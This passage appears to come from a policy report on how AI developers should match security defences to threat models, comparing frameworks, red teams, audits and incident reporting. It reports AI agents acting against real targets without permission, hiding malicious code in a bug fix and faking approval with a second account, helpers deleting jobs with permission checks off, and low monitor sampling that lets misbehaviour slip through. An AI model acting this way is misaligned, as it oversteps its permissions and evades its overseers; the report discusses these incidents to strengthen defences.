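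Participants thought the resource hub was fairly unimportant, but it ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it would be cheap and few people were working on it. The formula suits a charity or government office looking for neglected work much better than it suits a single developer. If ten other groups are working on confidential computing, the project's score falls, but a developer with unprotected weights needs the technology just as much.

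The ranking also compares projects rather than threats. The top item is advice for the US government, because no company can threaten a foreign government with sanctions. The most useful result for a developer may be that rules for AI agents scored about as high as the two leading measures against states. These participants, at least, no longer treated the danger from a company's own systems as a side issue.

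Several members of the team have declared a financial interest. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells mock attacks, model evaluations and security audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo are among its founders and own shares. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the paper says Irregular could profit if people follow its recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers, who had read these disclosures, to look for signs of bias.

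The results deserve consideration despite these interests. The project with the highest importance score is a national deterrence strategy, which Irregular doesn't sell. But audits and mock attacks, which it does sell, have the second and third highest scores for cost-effectiveness. A developer should want a second opinion on those scores before spending much money based on them.

### Where protections conflict

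In practice, a defence against one threat can make another worse. The example didn't include this effect, since each package reduced some threats and left the others unchanged.

Secrecy that keeps information from spies can also hide leaders' misuse of unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes making such misuse harder to hide through "targeted transparency", in which the company gives selected outsiders the information they need. This exposes less to spies than full publication would.

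Developers can be open about some things with little risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency can reveal vulnerabilities and trade secrets, but argues that current practice is so immature that companies can often improve either transparency or security without sacrificing the other. For instance, publishing who has the authority to pause a model would not help a thief. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said after the break-in at his company that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

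*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares the debate over AI transparency with a much older one in computer security, where many specialists distrust defences that work only while they stay secret. The comparison supports publishing safeguards and incident reports, because outsiders may find faults that the company has missed and can then repair. It doesn't support publishing everything, because a company can't take back a training method once it is public.

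**Monitoring staff can silence whistleblowers.** An engineer who collects documents for a regulator looks much like one who collects them for a rival. Thiergart and colleagues want close monitoring, as well as restrictions on what staff in the most sensitive posts can do after they leave. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt government-style vetting for AI companies. Such vetting can cover finances, foreign contacts, social media and mental health treatment. Those records could help a company catch a spy, but a vindictive manager could also use them against a critic.

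*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing deserves more attention in AI because trade secrecy hides so much from outsiders, but that legal protection is only a partial solution. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving staff a way to reach a regulator that its own security team can't monitor. Evidence of misconduct would rarely need to include the weights or a full training method, so the channel could exclude both. A dishonest employee could still use it to pass on some secrets, but that risk is probably worth accepting for a check on executives.

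**Government help with security can give the government power over AI companies.** Only a government can provide counterintelligence support and some kinds of secure site, according to Gekker and colleagues, and companies may also need its help to vet staff. But a government that vets staff could exclude people for political reasons, and one that owns the buildings could demand the models.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that an agency with wide access to AI companies would attract attackers even if it never abused its position. An intruder might steal its information or use its powers to shut down legitimate work. The paper favors narrower measures over unrestricted access. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry, so that neither side controls the important decisions. Such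 a board would work better if some members were independent of both, since a company's leaders and a government might want the same thing.

Security slows research. For example, the draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data may rule out spreading one training run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which each site trains separately and staff carry encrypted disks between sites once a day to combine the results. Today's training runs exchange data constantly, so this would require very different training methods.

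The comparison of packages should include the delay. Isolation led vetting by 5.35 points in the original example, so it would lose that lead if the developer's lost work came to 5.35 points more under isolation than under vetting. Letting researchers test new code away from the weights, as the draft standard does, would reduce the delay but leave their methods less well protected.

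## Checking that protections match the chosen threats

A developer can choose sensibly which threats to defend against and still build the wrong defences, or build the right ones and let them lapse. Checking for either failure means comparing what the developer does with what it has promised. The check starts with the promises, because nobody can hold a developer to stopping an attacker it never mentioned.

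### Whom the written promises cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for preventing severe harm from their models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds the companies that sign it and lets them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are worded almost identically, require frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer whose plan leaves out foreign spies may still comply with both laws.

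In the table, "general" means a broad phrase would include the attacker without naming it, and "developer decides" means the law lets the company decide in its own plan.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Named | General | Named | General | Developer decides |
| States | Advanced attacks excluded | General | Beyond the standard for misuse risks | General | Developer decides |
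| Ordinary insiders | Covered unless "sophisticated" | General | Named | Named | Developer decides |
| Insiders working for a state | Excluded | General | General | General | Developer decides |
| Senior leaders | Named in advice to the industry | General | General | General | Developer decides |
| AI systems acting on their own | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the protections it now applies to its strongest models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several flaws that nobody else has discovered.

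In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this scope from excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to excluding "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that its models did not warrant protection against either group. In its view, the biological danger required many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It saw the danger from automated research as coming from the AI systems themselves.

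By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason. In a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anyone who read only the 2025 note would have come away with the more comforting explanation that Anthropic didn't need this defence, rather than that it didn't have it.

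The same policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its advice to the industry includes controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" this advice unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This could detect misuse by an executive, but it is a weaker promise than preventing it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

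Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. However, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse of a model's abilities "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The two rules could therefore leave out an employee who uses an unreleased model to cause harm. The framework also accepts security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that test, they could all pass with equally low security.

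OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, uses broader language and requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This excludes nobody, but a tester wouldn't know whether to imitate a student or an intelligence service. Anthropic's exclusions are more useful, even though they look worse, because a reader can see where the protection ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the laws, covers models in internal use "in some cases", and the risk it considers there is that a model gets round oversight. The framework concentrates on single incidents that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so another team has to deal with fraud in small sums.

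In a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, the EU Code requires companies to guard against insider threats, including AI models that commit sabotage or copy themselves out of the company's systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't call AI models insiders, but they require a plan for models that circumvent oversight. Every text therefore explicitly covers AI models, the newest source of danger, but readers mostly have to infer from general phrases that state-run insiders and senior leaders are covered, even though security services have known about those threats for generations.

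### Red teams and drills

A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The result means little unless the team resembles the attacker in the threat model, so Gekker and colleagues want standards for "adversary-calibrated" tests. A developer would need a team of about ten for several months to imitate a criminal syndicate at RAND's OC3 level. If it instead hires one consultant for two weeks and the consultant fails, it learns something about its security against lone hackers but almost nothing about its security against syndicates.

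A successful red team proves that a gap exists, but an unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence that there is none. For example, an attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

No company can hire a red team equal to a major state's top-priority operation. But a company can give a smaller team the access that such a state would probably gain, then see whether the inner barriers hold. This tests whether the limit on outgoing data works, for instance, but not how hard it would be for a real attacker to gain that access.

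To test protections against insiders, a tester with an ordinary employee's pass and permissions should try to remove a harmless file the size of the weights. Anthropic (2026) lists simulated insider attacks among the security measures it planned in October 2024. Delaney and colleagues would add a version in which the insider has an intelligence service's help. By that standard, Anthropic's exclusion of state-run insiders is a reason to run this version, because the result would show how large the uncovered risk is.

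Developers can also use AI to red-team their monitoring. They can give a model a harmful goal, or train one to be a saboteur, and see whether the monitoring catches it. People can test the monitoring too. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that watches Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. These tests show whether monitoring can catch known kinds of sabotage, but a model with its own reasons to hide might choose a kind that nobody has tried.

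In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with weakened safeguards and deliberate access to the internet. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets without permission. According to rud.is, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. That approval would have satisfied a two-person rule that counts accounts instead of people.

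Drills test how people respond, so they should come without warning. The mock attacks at Y-12, the American uranium site, provided almost no useful evidence because the guards knew about them in advance. An AI developer could send a realistic alert to its on-call staff at three in the morning and time how long they take to pause the run. An obvious pass mark is OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that a serious alert is false.

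In another drill, testers send the people who approve access to the weights a request with a plausible but inadequate reason. If the approvers wrongly accept one such request in 20, an insider who could keep asking would have about an even chance of success by the fourteenth attempt. The approvers therefore need to report bad requests as well as refuse them, and the drill should check that they do. Someone outside the team under test has to know about each drill, so that nobody halts real work for days or calls the police. A good result applies only to the shift that was on duty.

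### What an auditor can establish

The results of red-team exercises and drills usually go to the company that commissioned them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test while a copy of its weights is stored on a poorly protected server.

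Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

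An audit that depends on documents supplied by a company's executives is poor protection against those executives. It works better against ordinary lapses that management would want to know about, such as an administrator with too much access.

An audit can also miss threats the company has excluded. If the auditor only checks a developer's claims, a developer that claims no protection against state-run insiders can pass without having any. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well, which would reveal the exclusion. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they recommend exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

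Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its policy requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Reviewers see nearly everything, must have no financial interest in the company, and publish their disagreements. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it with a policy that protects against the wrong people.

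### Incidents and internal models

Real incidents are better evidence than rehearsals, as long as someone notices them. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

A report can show how a defence failed, but not how many other failures went unseen. rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the helpers, so Anthropic learned of the problem only from the damage, and might have missed it if the helper had quietly copied something instead. The company believes that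 the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Outsiders also have to ask what an incident report covers. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models in July, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models and what period the company had searched, whether there had been other incidents, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic later found a fourth case. A useful report would include this information in its first version.

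Internal models need their own review because the public may never see them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work and had no plans to sell it. Delaney and colleagues want the developer of such a model to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that its use is acceptably safe. They recommend one argument about the AI system and another about human insiders. Each should cover means, motive and opportunity, the same headings METR used, and include the strongest objections to its own conclusion.

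Such a review can reveal gaps that no test of the model would find. Anthropic's monitors check all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2 per cent of others. If an agent's misbehaviour were spread over 100 exchanges sampled randomly at that rate, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of the monitors checking any of them. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk came from traffic sampled at this rate.

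A review's conclusion depends on its standard of comparison. Delaney and colleagues ask whether an internal model adds meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. This focuses the review on new risks, but it also makes a dangerous internal model look acceptable if a public one is already dangerous. It is sensible to add an absolute standard, as Anthropic does by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, whatever its competitors are doing. Regulators also need enough expertise to judge whether the reports they receive are sound.

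### Signs of a bad fit

The easiest mismatch to find is an attacker that the company names but has never tested its defences against. For each attacker in the framework, a reader can ask for the latest test that imitated it, who ran it and what they found. Public documents often don't include this information. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but redacts the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There are good security reasons for the redactions, but they mean that only someone with access to the full report can judge whether the controls match the threats.

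Excluding an attacker from a threat model becomes dangerous when nobody else has taken responsibility for stopping them. In the nuclear industry, the state is supposed to deal with attackers too strong for a plant's guards. Anthropic excluded sophisticated and state-run insiders in 2025 and explained in its changelog why it need not stop them, but it did not name anyone who would. An agency may be helping in secret, but a developer should at least be able to tell its board which agency it is.

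A threat model can also predate the AI models it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required extra safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not yet specifying those safeguards. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. That same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI seems to have still been working out the details of its response when it already had the model.

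Sometimes the list of threats is out of date. Anthropic's policy has four main threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI and automated research. Hacking isn't one of them, although according to rud.is it drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else.

The worst sign is an incident that leads to no changes, but the 2026 incidents did lead to some. Anthropic, for example, now tests its models before release on a wrongly configured hacking exercise that they can't solve within the rules. But a company can fix a specific fault without fixing the underlying weakness. After the incident with the deleted jobs, Anthropic added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping permission checks. Its monitoring of past activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, so a different fault could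 go unnoticed in the same way.

A control that can fail unnoticed deserves extra suspicion. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so for eleven months the lack of alarms looked like a good sign. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

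### When to look again

Fixed review dates alone are not enough to keep a threat model current, because important changes can happen between them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. A developer could do the same for its threat model. The table lists events that should prompt a review.

| Event | What to examine again |
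|---|---|
| A model gains a new capability | Who would now want to steal it, and what it could do from inside the company |
| Another developer reports an incident | Whether the same route exists here, and whether old logs show anyone using it |
| New staff, contractors or AI agents get access | Which assets they can reach, and whether the monitoring covers them |
| Attackers get better tools | Whether the grades of attacker still match real people |
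| The company rents computing from a new supplier | Whether the supplier's security is as good as its own |
| A new defence closes one route | Where attackers will go next |

Safety cases that rest on what a model can't do are the most likely to go out of date as capability grows. Better tools change which attackers belong in which grade. CyberScoop reports that the misuse Anthropic described in September 2026 included Chinese undergraduates running a workshop for hacking tools, so a framework that treats undergraduates as weak attackers should be reviewed. New defences can also make other attacks more attractive. Anthropic expects its weights to become more tempting to steal as it makes distillation and anonymous use of its models harder.

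Small changes can add up even if none seems important on its own. Ten changes that each raise the risk by 7 per cent will together nearly double it. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose a report every three months as a backstop, and a full update within 14 days if something has seriously undermined the existing safety case. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

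Such deadlines start to run only when the company decides that the risk has risen, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. It would be safer to write down some triggers that need no judgement, such as the first use of a new model on the cluster that holds the weights, any new group of contractors with access to unreleased models, or any incident serious enough for another developer to report to a regulator. Someone outside the team that wants to use the model should be able to start the review. If a review removes an attacker from the list, the developer should record the reason, as the IAEA requires for nuclear sites, and name whoever has agreed to deal with that attacker instead.
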